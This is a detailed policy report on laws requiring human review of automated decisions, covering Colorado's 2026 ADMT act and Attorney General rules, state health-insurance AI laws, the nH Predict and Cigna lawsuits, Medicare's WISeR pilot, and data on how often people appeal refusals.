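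The old act had been due to take effect on June 30, according to Greenberg Traurig's *Colorado Repeals and Replaces the Colorado AI Act*. Some news coverage missed the repeal. Tech Times' *Colorado's AI Law Takes Effect June 30* (2026), published on June 8, wrongly told readers that they would have a right to appeal from that date.

| | 2024 act (never in force) | 2026 act (from January 1, 2027) |
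|---|---|---|
| Role of the software | Substantial factor in the decision | Materially influences the decision |
| Second look | Appeal, with human review "if technically feasible" | Human review and reconsideration, "to the extent commercially reasonable" |
| What the reviewer must do | Not defined | Defined |
| What the person learns after a refusal | Principal reasons | Role the software played |

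The legislature also dropped the old act's duty of reasonable care, its risk-management programs and its impact assessments, according to Davis Polk's *Colorado repeals and replaces landmark AI Act*. The result was mixed for people seeking human review, because the new law gives companies a defense based on cost but defines review in a way that makes a token one unlawful.

Neither act includes an opt-out. People can still opt out of some profiling under Colorado's separate privacy law, but under the 2026 act they can ask for human review only after a decision has gone against them.

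### Which decisions the new act covers

Colorado's *Senate Bill 26-189* defines ADMT broadly, as technology that processes personal data and produces output that someone uses "to make, guide, or assist" a decision about an individual. The act's main duties apply only when that output materially influences a consequential decision. To do so, the output must be more than a trivial factor in the decision and must affect the outcome, for example by ranking, scoring or recommending people, or by limiting the options.

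If software ranks 200 job applicants and a recruiter reads only the top 20 applications, the ranking has affected the outcome for the other 180, even though the recruiter chooses whom to hire. A program that sorts the applications by date does not count as affecting the outcome, because the act excludes incidental and clerical uses. The act also excludes tools that a person uses solely to summarize or organize information for human review.

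An adverse outcome can be a refusal, the end of a benefit, or a material reduction in what someone gets. Worse terms can also count if they are likely to limit the person's access compared with that of similar people. A renter offered an apartment with double the usual deposit may therefore have a right to review if they can't afford the deposit.

The list of covered areas is longer than California's, but several have large exceptions. Insurers subject to Colorado's existing law on insurance algorithms count as complying with the act in their insurance business. Most health care organizations covered by federal privacy law are exempt, except as employers. When they use software to decide who qualifies for financial assistance, they must still tell patients how to request human review "where applicable". Schools and colleges under the federal student privacy law can use their existing complaint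 procedures.

The act also excludes fraud prevention, "including identity verification", so it probably doesn't cover systems like the smartphone identity check in the Blueprint's Colorado example, and it might not cover a system like Michigan's.

The act may not protect the woman who lost her food assistance over a mistyped digit. The list includes public benefits and mentions renewal decisions, but the act applies to a deployer that is "a person doing business in Colorado", and it does not specify whether a state agency is one. An agency might also describe its comparison of wage records as fraud prevention.

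### Notice and correction

Before using the software, the deployer must tell people that it will, though a prominent public notice or a link near the application form is enough. If the result is adverse, the deployer must send the person a second notice within 30 days describing the decision, the software's role and the person's rights. This notice must also explain how to find out which product the deployer used, what kinds of personal data went into it and where the data came from.

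This second notice is the more useful one because it reaches people when they have something to contest. The legislature left the details to the Attorney General, who had to adopt rules by January 1, 2027. The Colorado Department of Law (2026), which the Attorney General heads, published a draft on August 11, 2026. It wrote in the statement of purpose that the relevant part is meant to give consumers an effective and non-burdensome way to use their rights.

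The August draft of the Colorado Department of Law's *Automated Decision-Making Technology & Conversational Artificial Intelligence Service Rules* restored much of what the legislature had removed. Deployers would have to give the principal reasons for an adverse outcome, and citing "internal standards or policies" would not be specific enough. They would also have to disclose any score that was one of those reasons. In one of the draft's examples, a tenant who was asked to pay a double deposit learns that software rated the risk of property damage at 82 out of 100.

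A person who receives this notice can ask for the data behind the decision and have factual errors corrected. If the company got the data from someone else and has no documents to support it, the person's word would be enough under the draft. The person could then have the decision made again with the corrected data. No human has to take part in the new decision, and one may not be needed if the error was only a mistyped digit.

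However, the act does not require companies to correct opinions, predictions or scores. Someone whose data are accurate but who thinks the software judged them badly has to request human review instead.

### What makes a review meaningful

The act defines meaningful human review by who carries it out and how. The deployer must designate a reviewer who has authority to approve, modify or override the decision. That person must also:

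1. consider "relevant, available primary evidence";
2. have training to conduct the review;
3. "not default to the system output";
4. have enough information to understand the output's intended use, its material limitations, the categories of data that went into it, and the principal factors behind it.

The last element does not require anyone to reveal source code or other trade secrets. Developers must give deployers instructions for human review where it applies, because an employer that bought a hiring tool may not otherwise know what its scores mean.

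The first and third elements do the most to distinguish this review from simply signing off on the software's output. The reviewer must look at the primary evidence, which presumably means the material behind a score, such as pay stubs or a landlord's reference. The reviewer can still agree with the software, but cannot assume it is right unless the applicant proves otherwise. This part of the definition is aimed at automation bias, which California's test for human involvement addresses only indirectly.

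It will be hard to prove that a reviewer defaulted to the output. If reviewers uphold 95 of every 100 refusals, they may be deferring to the software, or the software may be right 95% of the time. The August draft dealt with this partly by requiring the deployer to keep a record of each review, including the reviewer's identity and training, the times of the review, the evidence available, and a written justification. The person who asked for the review would get reasons specific to their evidence, not a general description of how the software works. Records showing that someone reviewed 40 refusals in an hour and gave the same paragraph of reasons for each would be good evidence of a violation.

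The draft also required reviewers to be more independent than the act did. Whenever feasible, the reviewer could not be the original decision-maker or that person's subordinate. Senior managers could not steer the result, and the company would have to protect the reviewer from retaliation. These conditions resemble the requirement of an impartial official in *Goldberg*, but the reviewer would still work for the company or at its request. Finally, ADMT could not assist in the review, so a company could not have a second AI system check the first and an employee approve the answer.

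In the draft, the reviewer first had to work out what kind of review could change the result. If the software seemed to have malfunctioned, the review might consist of fixing it and running the case again. If it had lacked important information or the case was unusual, the reviewer would probably have to consider new evidence. The draft illustrated this with a tenant whose landlord declined to renew a lease:

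- In one version, the software counted rental violations without recording that an investigation had cleared the tenant. Running it again would not help, so the reviewer has to read the tenant's evidence.
- In another, the data are accurate and show a perfect record, so the reviewer suspects a fault. The company may have to audit the software, and if it cannot fix the fault, a person has to judge the evidence afresh.

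In a third example, the review is much less demanding. Software refuses a shopper who applies for a store credit card at the checkout. The reviewer confirms only that the software worked properly and that the shopper's credit score was below the cutoff, and does not look at the underlying evidence.

This example is hard to reconcile with the act, which requires the reviewer to consider relevant primary evidence if it is available. The likely explanation is that the cutoff is a fixed rule, so once the reviewer confirms the score, nothing else could change the answer. But the score may reflect someone else's unpaid bill, and the shopper would have to find that error and use the right to correction.

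### What "commercially reasonable" means

The legislature did not define the phrase that determines whether anyone gets a review. Soon after the act passed, the employment law firm Ogletree asked whether an employer that rejected thousands of applicants would have to reconsider every one, and whether the answer would differ for fifteen people screened out by a resume-sorting tool.

The August draft did not answer with a number. It listed factors for deployers to weigh together:

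- the type of review;
- the size of the harm and whether it can be reversed;
- how useful the available evidence would be;
- the deployer's size and capacity;
- the extra cost and the technical feasibility;
- whether qualified reviewers are available.

The deployer would have to prove with specific evidence that a review was not commercially reasonable. This burden of proof matters more than the list, because an applicant does not know a company's staffing costs. It also means a company could not simply announce in advance that it never reviews refusals.

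The draft also presumed that review was commercially reasonable if the adverse outcome was a "severe and irreversible denial of a basic human need", unless the deployer showed that review was technically or financially impossible or could not change the result. The draft applied this presumption to the tenant who lost a lease. It is less clear whether it would help a man who was refused one apartment but could rent another nearby, since his loss may be neither severe nor irreversible.

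Ogletree's large employer would therefore have an argument but could not be sure of winning. Losing one job application usually does less harm than losing a home, which favors the employer. However, the employer would have to review only the rejections of applicants who asked. If 2,000 people are rejected and 40 request a review, the employer would have to pay for only 40 reviews. Its case would be much stronger if 1,500 asked.

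### Time limits

Under the August draft, a deployer had 10 days to acknowledge a request and 45 days to complete the review. It also had to suspend the adverse outcome in the meantime where possible. For someone already receiving a benefit, this suspension comes close to the protection in *Goldberg*.

A suspension does much less for a new applicant. In the California example, a landlord's software confused a man with someone of the same name who owed rent. In Colorado, he would probably have a right to a notice even if a leasing agent had seen the score and made the final decision herself. But the notice could take 30 days and the review another 45, and someone else may have moved in by then. Suspending the refusal would not oblige the landlord to give him the apartment. The problem that led lawmakers to consider exempting competitive decisions remains, although the words "where possible"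 let deployers avoid its worst consequences.

### When a person has seen the score

The August draft offered two competing tests for when software materially influences a decision. The choice between them would determine whether the law covered some of the most common recruiting tools, as Fisher Phillips' *Colorado Releases Proposed Rulebook for AI-Assisted Hiring and Employment Decisions* pointed out.

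The Attorney General chose between them in an interim draft dated October 6. An output would be presumed to have influenced a decision if it concerned the person, the decision-maker had reviewed it, and it was consistent with the outcome. The deployer could rebut this by showing, for instance, that the decision-maker had independently reviewed substantial other information.

The U.S. Chamber of Commerce, the country's largest business federation, objected that the presumption treated correlation as causation (Crenshaw, 2026). A trained reviewer who reached the same conclusion as the software for separate reasons would trigger it, so an accurate tool would be more likely to fall under the law than an inaccurate one. The Chamber also argued that the presumption would reduce the incentive to have human reviewers at all.

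The first point is logically right, since agreement alone cannot show whether the reviewer followed the score. But someone has to bear that uncertainty, and only the company can record what its staff looked at. A rejected applicant could almost never prove that a recruiter had relied on a score.

The Attorney General adopted rules on November 19. According to *Human in the Loop Just Became a Burden of Proof* (Staney, 2026), the rules presume material influence if the software produces an output such as a rank, score or recommendation about a person and the deployer reviews it "before or during the decision-making process". The presumption no longer appears to require that the decision match the output. If so, it is broader than the presumption in the wording that the Chamber disliked and succeeded in removing.

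One example in the adopted rules is a hiring manager who interviews every candidate, reviews their work samples and sees their AI scores. The presumption applies, but the manager can probably rebut it with evidence of that review, whereas a manager who just hires the top name on a ranked list cannot. Relevant evidence includes whether the decision-maker had the necessary time, expertise and authority, and whether the employer made a decision that differed from the output.

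Colorado's rule is nearly the reverse of California's, under which the business initially decides for itself whether its reviewer was sufficiently involved. In Colorado, the business is covered by default and needs evidence to show otherwise. If an employer in each state used the same software and had equally careless recruiters, both could claim that a human made the decision, but only the Colorado employer would have to be able to support the claim.

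### What changed between the drafts and the final rules

Business groups mostly wanted more time and less detail. The American Financial Services Association (AFSA), which represents consumer lenders, warned in September that companies might have only two months to prepare once the rules were settled. AFSA (2026) called that too short to find qualified reviewers, train them, give them access to primary evidence and track their work. Law360's *Colo. AI Rules Face Calls For Longer Compliance Window* reported that technology, banking and other groups raised the same concern at the October 26 hearing and complained of conflicts with existing laws.

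The delay in the rulemaking supports them. The office had planned to circulate a revised draft by September 23, according to the Colorado Attorney General's *Colorado Automated Decision-Making Technology & Chatbot Safety Rulemaking*, but the interim draft is dated almost two weeks later. Companies then had about six weeks between the rules being adopted and the law taking effect. But the act's definition of a meaningful review had been public since May, so they could have started hiring and training reviewers well before they knew the details.

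The Chamber wanted the duties to start at least 12 months after the final rules were published, or in stages. The Attorney General instead offered to focus enforcement on "egregious and intentional violations" while companies adjusted. Crenshaw replied that such a statement is not binding and that the office had not defined its terms.

The Chamber also thought the interim draft's rule on human review, Rule 8.7, was too prescriptive. Crenshaw wrote that the act requires only a trained reviewer with authority to override the decision. But the act also requires the reviewer to consider primary evidence, not default to the output, and understand how the software produced it. The Chamber had a better case against the rules on scores. It feared that people could use disclosed scores to work out how a fraud or credit model operates, and wanted companies to disclose the categories of data behind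 a score instead. But an applicant who learns only that "rental history" counted would not know how heavily it counted against them.

Privacy and consumer groups took the opposite position. In July, before the first draft, the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC, 2026), the Consumer Federation of America and the children's advocacy group Fairplay welcomed the department's use of its rulemaking power. The three groups filed further comments in October calling for stronger rules, and EPIC lawyer Kara Williams testified at the hearing.

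The adopted rules kept the central parts of the August draft on human review. Staney reports that deployers still have 10 days to confirm a request and 45 to finish the review, and that AI still "may not assist" in it. Deployers have 15 days to answer a request for more information. A law firm's analysis that he links to describes the rules as a "roadmap" for commercial reasonableness, which suggests guidance rather than a fixed definition. As of December 3, the rules were adopted but not yet final.

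### Who can enforce the right

If a company refuses someone a review, that person cannot sue under the act. Only the Attorney General can enforce it, although people keep their rights under other laws, including the right to sue over discrimination.

If the Attorney General thinks that a company can fix a violation, the office must first give it notice and 60 days to do so. A company that ignored a request for review could avoid a penalty by carrying one out within that time. The office does not have to wait if the company violated the act knowingly or repeatedly. This requirement expires at the start of 2030.

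The legislature gave the department $46,190 for the act's first budget year, assuming it would need 0.4 of a full-time employee. Someone working two days a week cannot check many reviewers' files. The office will probably rely on complaints, which is more realistic in Colorado than in California because Colorado requires that people be told about the software even when a person was involved. From January 2028 the Attorney General must report each year on enforcement actions and cure periods, but that duty expires with the cure period. Nobody has to publish how many people request reviews or how many win them.

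### The xAI lawsuit and federal pressure

For now, even the Attorney General cannot enforce the act. xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, sued in April 2026 over the 2024 act, which was then due to take effect in June. Mills (2026) reported in *Colorado AI Rules Head to October Hearing Amid Lawsuit* that enforcement was suspended. According to Staney, a court order keeps the suspension in place until two weeks after the judge rules. It was still in place in early December. Because the legislature has repealed the act xAI first challenged, the judge may have to decide how much of the dispute remains.

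The order does not change the start date. Companies will still have to give people notices and reviews for decisions they make from January 1, 2027, but a company that refuses will face no immediate penalty under the act.

The federal government has also opposed Colorado's approach. In December 2025 President Trump signed an executive order that told the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws, and threatened to withhold some broadband funding from states with laws the administration considers onerous. The order singled out Colorado's 2024 act, saying its ban on "algorithmic discrimination" could force AI systems to produce false results. This was an objection to the duty to prevent discrimination, which the legislature has since dropped, not to the right to have a person reconsider a refusal.

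An executive order cannot repeal a state law. Congress could override such a law, but a bill to do so was stuck in committee in June 2026, according to Tech Times. In early December, Colorado's act was still due to take effect on January 1.

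## When must a person decide before a refusal takes effect?

Colorado's right to human review applies only after a company has refused someone, and only if that person asks for it. A rule that a person must decide on each refusal before it takes effect avoids both limits. American lawmakers have used this rule most widely in health insurance, where insurers often require doctors to get approval, called prior authorization, before providing a treatment. Insurers can refuse a treatment they consider medically unnecessary, and a patient who cannot afford it may go without while an appeal is pending.

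### California's SB 1120

California had a rule of this kind before it passed one about AI. Only a licensed physician, or another health professional competent to judge the clinical issues, could refuse care as medically unnecessary, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1120* (2024). But the law limited what an "individual" could do, so an insurer might have argued that it did not apply to software.

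In 2024, the California legislature passed an act under which software "shall not deny, delay, or modify health care services" on grounds of medical necessity (AGORA, *California SB 1120*, 2024).

Suppose a man is in a rehabilitation hospital after a stroke, and his doctor asks the insurer to pay for a third week. The insurer's software compares him with thousands of earlier patients and predicts that he should be ready to leave after two. Before the insurer can refuse the request, a licensed professional must consider his doctor's recommendation, his medical history and his individual circumstances. If he lives alone on the third floor and cannot yet climb stairs, the reviewer has to take that into account.

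The software must use the patient's own clinical information and cannot rely solely on data about a group. It must not discriminate unlawfully or "supplant" the judgment of health care providers. Insurers must periodically review its accuracy and let regulators inspect the software.

If the reviewer refuses the third week, the insurer must give the man the clinical reasons and the criteria it used. It must also give his doctor the reviewer's name and direct telephone number, which makes it harder for the insurer to blame the refusal on software. Because his care is already under way, the insurer cannot end it until his doctor has agreed to a suitable care plan. For new requests, the insurer must decide within five business days of receiving the information it needs, or within 72 hours if the patient's health is in serious and imminent danger.

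Software can still organize records, compare a request with clinical guidelines and recommend an answer. It can probably also approve requests by itself, because the ban in the final act mentions only denials, delays and modifications. Three insurance trade associations had opposed the bill unless lawmakers removed a requirement for a clinician's final approval of decisions involving AI. However, the sentence after the ban reserves any "determination of medical necessity" to a licensed professional. Read literally, that would include approvals, although elsewhere the statute lets an insurer's ordinary staff approve requests.

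The act gives much less detail about how reviewers should work. It does not set a minimum time for a review or a maximum caseload, and reviewers can see the software's recommendation before opening the file. State regulators can fine insurers that break the rules.

### Similar laws in other states

Arizona, Maryland, Nebraska and Texas passed laws on the subject in 2025, and seven more states followed in 2026, according to RISE's *AI health insurance laws* (2026), a summary from an industry body. The wording varies in ways that could matter to patients:

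| State | Who or what may refuse care as medically unnecessary | Other requirements |
|---|---|---|
| Arizona | A medical director, who reviews each denial using independent judgment | No sole reliance on anyone else's recommendation |
| Nebraska | AI cannot be the sole basis | Insurers disclose their use of AI |
| Washington, from June 2026 | Only a licensed physician or health professional | Insurers report the share of denials that AI aided |
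| Iowa, from July 2026 | A qualified reviewer or clinical peer; AI cannot be the sole basis | The requesting doctor learns the reviewer's qualifications |
| Georgia, from 2027 | A human reviewer, with a clinical peer taking part | AI cannot override the peer's judgment |
| Utah, from 2027 | A person using independent medical judgment | Insurers publish approval and denial figures |
| Colorado, from 2027 | A competent regulated professional reviews the denial | Periodic checks of the software's accuracy |

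Nebraska's wording is the weakest of these, at least on its face. It raises the same problem as "solely" in European law, since an insurer can say an employee's approval was also part of the basis. Washington follows California more closely by requiring reviewers to consider the same three kinds of evidence, as the National Law Review's *Additional States Continue Legislative Trend with New Laws* (2026) explains.

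Arizona's law began as a bill about AI, but the American Medical Association reports that lawmakers adopted a general duty for the medical director to review each denial. Because the duty applies equally to a recommendation from a neural network, a simple checklist or a junior employee, nobody has to argue about what counts as AI.

Alabama's law focuses more on what the software considers. It requires insurers to base decisions on the patient's history and circumstances, and to certify every year that their AI does not rely on group datasets, according to Holland & Knight (2026).

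Washington's new reports will show how many denials involved AI, but a more useful figure would be how often reviewers rejected the software's recommendation. If reviewers almost never did, regulators would have reason to examine the files.

Most of these laws concern medical necessity, but insurers have other ways to pay less. One is downcoding, which means paying a claim as if the doctor had provided a cheaper service. Indiana has barred insurers from using AI as the sole basis for downcoding without a professional's review of the medical record, and Illinois will require human review from 2028.

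State insurance laws generally do not govern Medicare Advantage, the private plans that many older and disabled Americans choose in place of traditional Medicare, but federal rules impose a similar duty. A physician or other professional with suitable expertise must review a refusal on grounds of medical necessity before the plan issues it, according to *Medicare Program; Implementation of Prior Authorization for Select Services* (2025) from CMS, the federal agency that runs Medicare. In February 2024, CMS told plans that using an algorithm would break the rules if it based coverage decisions on a larger dataset "instead of the individual patient's medical history", the doctor's recommendations or clinical notes, according to the AAMC, which represents medical schools and teaching hospitals.

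The Biden administration proposed further limits on AI in these plans, including a ban on discriminating against patients. Patil and Graham reported in *The Trump Administration's First Regulatory Action on Medicare Advantage* that CMS left these limits out of the rule it issued in April 2025. The duty to have a clinician review refusals remained.

### The nH Predict and Cigna cases

Two lawsuits show how a company can have clinicians on staff and still face the accusation that nobody really decided.

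In 2023 the estates of deceased Medicare Advantage patients sued UnitedHealth over nH Predict, a tool that estimates how long a patient will need care after leaving hospital. They alleged that the company used the estimates to stop paying for rehabilitation too early, leaving families to pay for care the patients still needed. They also alleged that managers told staff to keep stays within 1% of the tool's forecast and disciplined those who did not. On a forecast of 20 days, 1% is about five hours, which would leave almost no room for clinical judgment.

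UnitedHealth answered that nH Predict does not make coverage decisions and is a guide to the care a patient may need. The company said it bases its decisions on Medicare's criteria. In February 2025 a federal judge in Minnesota dismissed most of the claims because federal Medicare law displaced them, but let those for breach of contract and bad faith continue. The company's policy documents had told members that clinical staff and physicians would make the decisions. The ruling did not settle whether the allegations were true.

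ProPublica reported in 2023 that Cigna's doctors were signing off on denials in batches without opening patients' files. Legislators in Washington State later used the case to argue for their own law. In 2022, Cigna doctors denied more than 300,000 claims over two months and spent an average of 1.2 seconds on each, or about 100 hours in total, according to the Washington Senate Democrats' *Orwall bill to improve prior authorization transparency signed into law* (2026).

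Cigna said the process used simple software, not AI, to match claims for routine procedures with the diagnoses it covers. It added that the reviews took place after treatment, so they did not stop anyone from getting care. That argument is somewhat persuasive, but a patient whose claim is denied can still be billed. Members sued, arguing that their plans promised that a medical director would decide, and in March 2025 a federal judge in California allowed part of the case to proceed.

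Cigna's doctors were licensed, so a law that specified only who must decide would have done little to stop the practice. SB 1120 is stronger because it also specifies what the reviewer must consider, including a medical history that no one could consider in 1.2 seconds. It deals less directly with the pressure alleged in the UnitedHealth case. A reviewer could read the whole file, disagree with the forecast and follow it anyway to keep her job. Arizona and Utah come closer to addressing this by requiring independent judgment, but a regulator would have to find out how the company treats staff who disagree with the software.

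### Medicare's pilot

Traditional Medicare has rarely required doctors to get approval in advance. In January 2026 CMS began a six-year pilot, the Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction Model (WISeR), that requires advance approval in Arizona, New Jersey, Ohio, Oklahoma, Texas and Washington. The pilot covers services that CMS considers prone to fraud or waste, such as steroid injections for back pain and implanted nerve stimulators. Private companies review the requests using AI and other software.

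Software can approve a request, and CMS wants it to wherever possible. But a clinician with relevant expertise must review every refusal, according to CMS's *WISeR Model Frequently Asked Questions*. If a request is refused, the doctor can resubmit it any number of times and ask to discuss it with another clinician. Doctors can also skip prior authorization, but then the company reviews the claim before Medicare pays. If Medicare denies the claim, the doctor or patient can appeal.

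Under CMS's *WISeR Model Payment Methodology*, a company in the pilot may receive a share of what Medicare would have spent on a service the company refused, if the refusal meets Medicare's criteria and is not overturned. CMS audits the companies' decisions, can cut payments for inaccurate or late decisions, and can remove a company from the pilot.

These safeguards may be weaker than they sound. The digital-rights group EFF sued for CMS's records and found that low quality scores reduce a company's payments by only 5% to 10%. The company also loses payment over a refusal only if someone appeals it and wins. The clinician who is supposed to check the software therefore works for a company that usually earns more when she agrees with a refusal.

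The records show that two of the companies refused more than 20,000 requests in the first three months. One of them, Virtix, refused more than it approved. These figures do not prove that the refusals were wrong, since CMS chose services that it thought doctors overused. But in March CMS told Virtix that its pattern of denials raised questions and that doctors had complained of blank or incomplete decision letters (Hanson, 2026, *AI Companies Stand to Gain From Medicare Savings as Patients Fear*).

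Delays have been a clearer problem. The companies are supposed to answer within three days, but in February one had 459 cases awaiting a decision letter, some of them 23 days old. EFF found a request that had gone unanswered for 83 days. The companies mostly blamed a rushed start. A rule that no refusal can take effect without a clinician does little for a patient in pain who gets no answer. The Ohio company told CMS that it would approve every request until its software was ready. Approval is a sensible default when the system fails, at least for services where waiting does more harm than an unnecessary treatment would.

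Patients in the six states received steroid injections 15% less often than trends elsewhere would predict, according to Brown University School of Public Health's *Medicare's prior-authorization pilot led to an immediate drop in use of services* (2026). Use of the other services in the study fell by nearly 20%. The researchers could not tell whether the care patients didn't receive was wasteful or necessary. They suggested that doctors may be adapting to the new system, which could mean that some have stopped requesting these services, leaving no request for a clinician to review.

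The pilot's future is uncertain. In July the Senate voted 50 to 46 against taking up a resolution to repeal it. A House committee had approved a bill to cut off its funding, but Congress passed a temporary spending law that left the pilot running. That law expires on December 11, 2026.

### Firing workers

California's legislature tried to extend the rule to employment. Senate Bill 7, which supporters called the "No Robo Bosses Act", would have barred employers from relying solely on software to discipline or fire a worker. If an employer relied primarily on the software's output, a person would have had to review that output and other relevant information, such as a supervisor's evaluation.

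Governor Newsom vetoed the bill in October 2025. In his veto message, he objected that its notice requirements would burden businesses using even harmless tools, without targeting particular abuses. He also wanted to see how well the California Privacy Protection Agency's new rules worked before adding another law.

Those rules are a limited substitute for the vetoed bill. If a covered company fires a warehouse worker because software rated him too slow, it can comply by letting him appeal afterwards to a human reviewer. Under the bill, a person would have had to look into the rating before the worker lost his job, and might have discovered that his scanner was broken. The veto message's complaint about notices gives little reason to reject this requirement for prior human review.

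### Oversight that loosens in stages

A requirement that a person decide first can be temporary. Suppose a state lets an AI system prescribe acne treatments without a doctor's visit, but a physician must approve every prescription for the first 100 patients. For the next 400 patients, physicians review the decisions afterwards. After that, they check a weekly sample.

If the AI can choose only from a short list of creams, most mistakes should do limited harm. This example concerns providing treatment, whereas the insurance laws concern refusals, but the same method could work for refusals too. People would decide every case while nobody knows how reliable the software is, and do less as evidence accumulates.

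The number of cases in each stage affects which errors the physicians are likely to find. If 1% of the AI's prescriptions were seriously wrong, there would be about a 37% chance of seeing no such error among the first 100 patients. After 500 patients, that chance would fall below 1%. One hundred cases are enough to find a common fault but not a rare one, and the physicians also have to recognize the errors they see.

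### Prior decision or appeal?

Requiring a human decision before a refusal takes effect protects people who would never appeal. Most people accused of fraud in Michigan's unemployment system never appealed. But a prior decision also takes far more work. Having a person decide every case in Michigan would have required nearly 14 times as many human decisions as hearing the appeals.

The insurance laws reduce this burden by letting software approve requests on its own. That is reasonable if wrongful refusals are the main concern, but no person checks for wrongful approvals.

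Rubber-stamping is probably also more likely in reviews before a refusal takes effect than in appeals. If 95 of every 100 refusals that software proposes are correct, a reviewer who agrees every time will be right 95% of the time and may go a whole morning without seeing a mistake. In an appeal, someone disputes a particular point, in person or by letter, which gives the reviewer a reason to question the software, though she may still defer to it.

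Health insurance is unusually well suited to requiring a human decision before a refusal because the patient's doctor has already submitted a recommendation and supporting records, which the reviewer can compare with the software's answer. The woman who lost her food assistance over a mistyped digit had no one to submit evidence for her, so a caseworker asked to approve the cut would have had little evidence besides the faulty wage record.

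A law can require both a human decision before a refusal and a way to contest the refusal. In California, a clinician must decide before an insurer refuses care, and the refusal letter must tell the patient how to file a grievance.

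## Do people use opt-outs and appeals when they have them?

Private Medicare plans must report how many patients contest a refusal of care. These reports are among the best evidence on how often people use a right to have a decision reconsidered. The figures cover every refusal, whether software, a clerk or a doctor was mainly responsible, so they show how people respond to refusals but can't be used to measure how often machines make mistakes.

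### One year of Medicare refusals

In 2024, Medicare Advantage insurers decided 52.8 million prior authorization requests, according to KFF's *Medicare Advantage Insurers Made Nearly 53 Million Prior Authorization Determinations in 2024* (2026). KFF is a health policy research organization. The insurers refused 4.1 million requests at least in part, for example by approving 10 of 14 therapy sessions. Patients and their doctors appealed 11.5% of these refusals, and the insurers fully or partly reversed 80.7% of the ones appealed. Those percentages work out roughly as follows:

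| What happened to the refusal | Number | Share of all refusals |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody appealed | 3,630,000 | 88.5% |
| Insurer reversed it on appeal, at least in part | 380,000 | 9.3% |
| Insurer upheld it on appeal | 91,000 | 2.2% |

About 3.6 million of the refusals were never appealed, though some doctors will have sent in a new request instead. The share appealed was 7.5% in 2019 and has risen since. It varies widely between insurers, from 1.6% at Kaiser, which mostly runs its own hospitals, to 19.9% at CVS.

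A federal rule made insurers publish refusal and reversal percentages for 2025, but not the number of appeals. KFF's *Prior Authorization Metrics Provide New Insights into Insurer Practices, but Gaps Remain* (2026) collected the percentages from the largest companies. Medicare Advantage insurers refused 12% of standard requests and reversed 67% of the refusals that people appealed. Private plans under Medicaid, the program for people on low incomes, refused 14% and reversed 47%. Plans on the federal insurance marketplace, HealthCare.gov, refused 18% and reversed 43%. The lower Medicare reversal rate may not be a real drop from 2024, because the 2025 figure omits urgent requests and smaller insurers. Without counts, an insurer that reports reversing 0% of refusals on appeal may have received no appeals.

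People with marketplace plans rarely appeal denied claims. Insurers denied about 85 million claims from in-network doctors and hospitals in 2024, and patients appealed at least 262,982 of them, or about 0.3%, according to KFF's *Claims Denials and Appeals in ACA Marketplace Plans in 2024* (2026). Insurers upheld roughly two-thirds of the denials that patients appealed. Patients then took at least 5,881 cases to an independent reviewer.

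The marketplace appeal rate probably understates people's willingness to appeal. These claims were filed after treatment, and a quarter of the reasons insurers gave for denying them were administrative, such as an incomplete or duplicate claim. Patients have little reason to appeal the denial of a duplicate. Only 5% of the reasons concerned medical necessity.

### Why the reversal rate does not apply to everyone refused

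A random sample suggests that far fewer than 81% of the year's 4.1 million Medicare refusals, or 3.3 million, were wrong. For *Some Medicare Advantage Organization Denials of Prior Authorization Requests Raise Concerns* (2022), the federal health department's inspector general (HHS OIG) sampled 250 prior authorization refusals that 15 large insurers issued during one week in June 2019. Coding experts read the files, and doctors examined the medical records in some of them. The inspector general estimated that 13% of the refused requests met Medicare's coverage rules and should have been approved. By contrast, insurers reversed about 75% of the refusals that patients and providers appealed in 2014–2016.

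At a 13% error rate, about 530,000 refusals in 2024 would have been wrongful. This is only an illustration, since the error rate may have changed since 2019, but it shows how misleading the reversal rate can be.

The most obvious reason for the gap is that people with strong cases are more likely to appeal. An appeal can also supply a document that was missing from the original request, in which case the insurer may have been right to refuse based on the information it had.

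Insurers may have their own reasons to reverse a refusal on appeal. If a Medicare Advantage insurer upholds its refusal, the case goes automatically to an independent reviewer, and losing there hurts the plan's public quality rating. KFF's *Medicare Advantage Insurers Deny Prior Authorization Requests for Post Acute Care* (2026) suggests that insurers may prefer to concede, which costs them little if few people appeal. The inspector general has suggested instead that the prospect of outside review makes insurers consider appeals more carefully. Either explanation could account for the lower reversal rates in Medicaid and marketplace plans, which have no automatic outside review. But if an insurer reverses a refusal only to avoid that review, the reversal is weak evidence that the refusal was wrong.

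Rates also differ sharply by type of care. The inspector general examined what 19 insurers did in June 2024 with requests for care after a hospital stay:

| Care requested | Requests refused | Refusals appealed | Appealed refusals reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long-term care hospital | 65% | 36% | 36% |
| Inpatient rehabilitation | 54% | 31% | 43% |
| Skilled nursing facility | 12% | 18% | 95% |

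HHS OIG's *Medicare Advantage Organizations Overturned Nearly All Appealed Prior Authorization Denials* (2026) took the 95% reversal rate as a sign that insurers had at first refused some patients care they needed, and raised concerns about the refusals nobody appealed. Healthcare Dive attributed the rate largely to UnitedHealth, which received 42% of the appeals and reversed 99.7% of those refusals. But the other insurers together must have reversed about 92% for the average to reach 95%. Selection in which refusals get appealed can explain part of such a rate, but it is hard to believe that the first reviews were careful.

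Fewer people appealed the nursing facility refusals, but a larger share of them won. The pattern was the same in traditional Medicare in 2022. Patients and suppliers appealed 1.5% of refusals for medical equipment and won 64% of those appeals. They appealed 20% of refusals for ambulance transport and won 26%. The types of care differ in other ways, but we would expect this pattern if people appeal weaker cases as appeals become more common. A law that made appealing easier might therefore correct more mistakes while lowering the share of appeals that succeed, and a regulator who looked only at that share would think the law had failed.

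The chance of winning an appeal also depends on its stage. *Reasons for and Outcomes of Medicare Part D Appeals*, a study of refusals to cover a class of diabetes and weight-loss drugs, found that patients seldom won once a case reached the independent reviewer.

Refusals that nobody appeals may still often be wrong. In Michigan's unemployment system, staff who rechecked the unappealed fraud findings reversed about 70% of them. The only way to learn the error rate in unappealed cases is to recheck a sample of them, as the inspector general did, or all of them, as Michigan did.

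### What people say they want

There is less evidence on opt-outs, partly because deployers often do not have to report how many people use them. Federal agencies, companies under Colorado's act, and organizations that receive requests under Article 22 of the GDPR have no such duty. Researchers have instead asked people what they would prefer.

Bosri, Lorimer and colleagues (2026), in *People can change, and patterns can be broken*, gave 777 people in the United States one of four scenarios, about hiring, prison sentences, mortgages or medical insurance premiums, and asked how acceptable a human or an automated decision would be. Participants significantly preferred a human in three of the four scenarios. Those who favored people often mentioned context and things that numbers do not capture, which is similar to the argument about facts the software has no field for.

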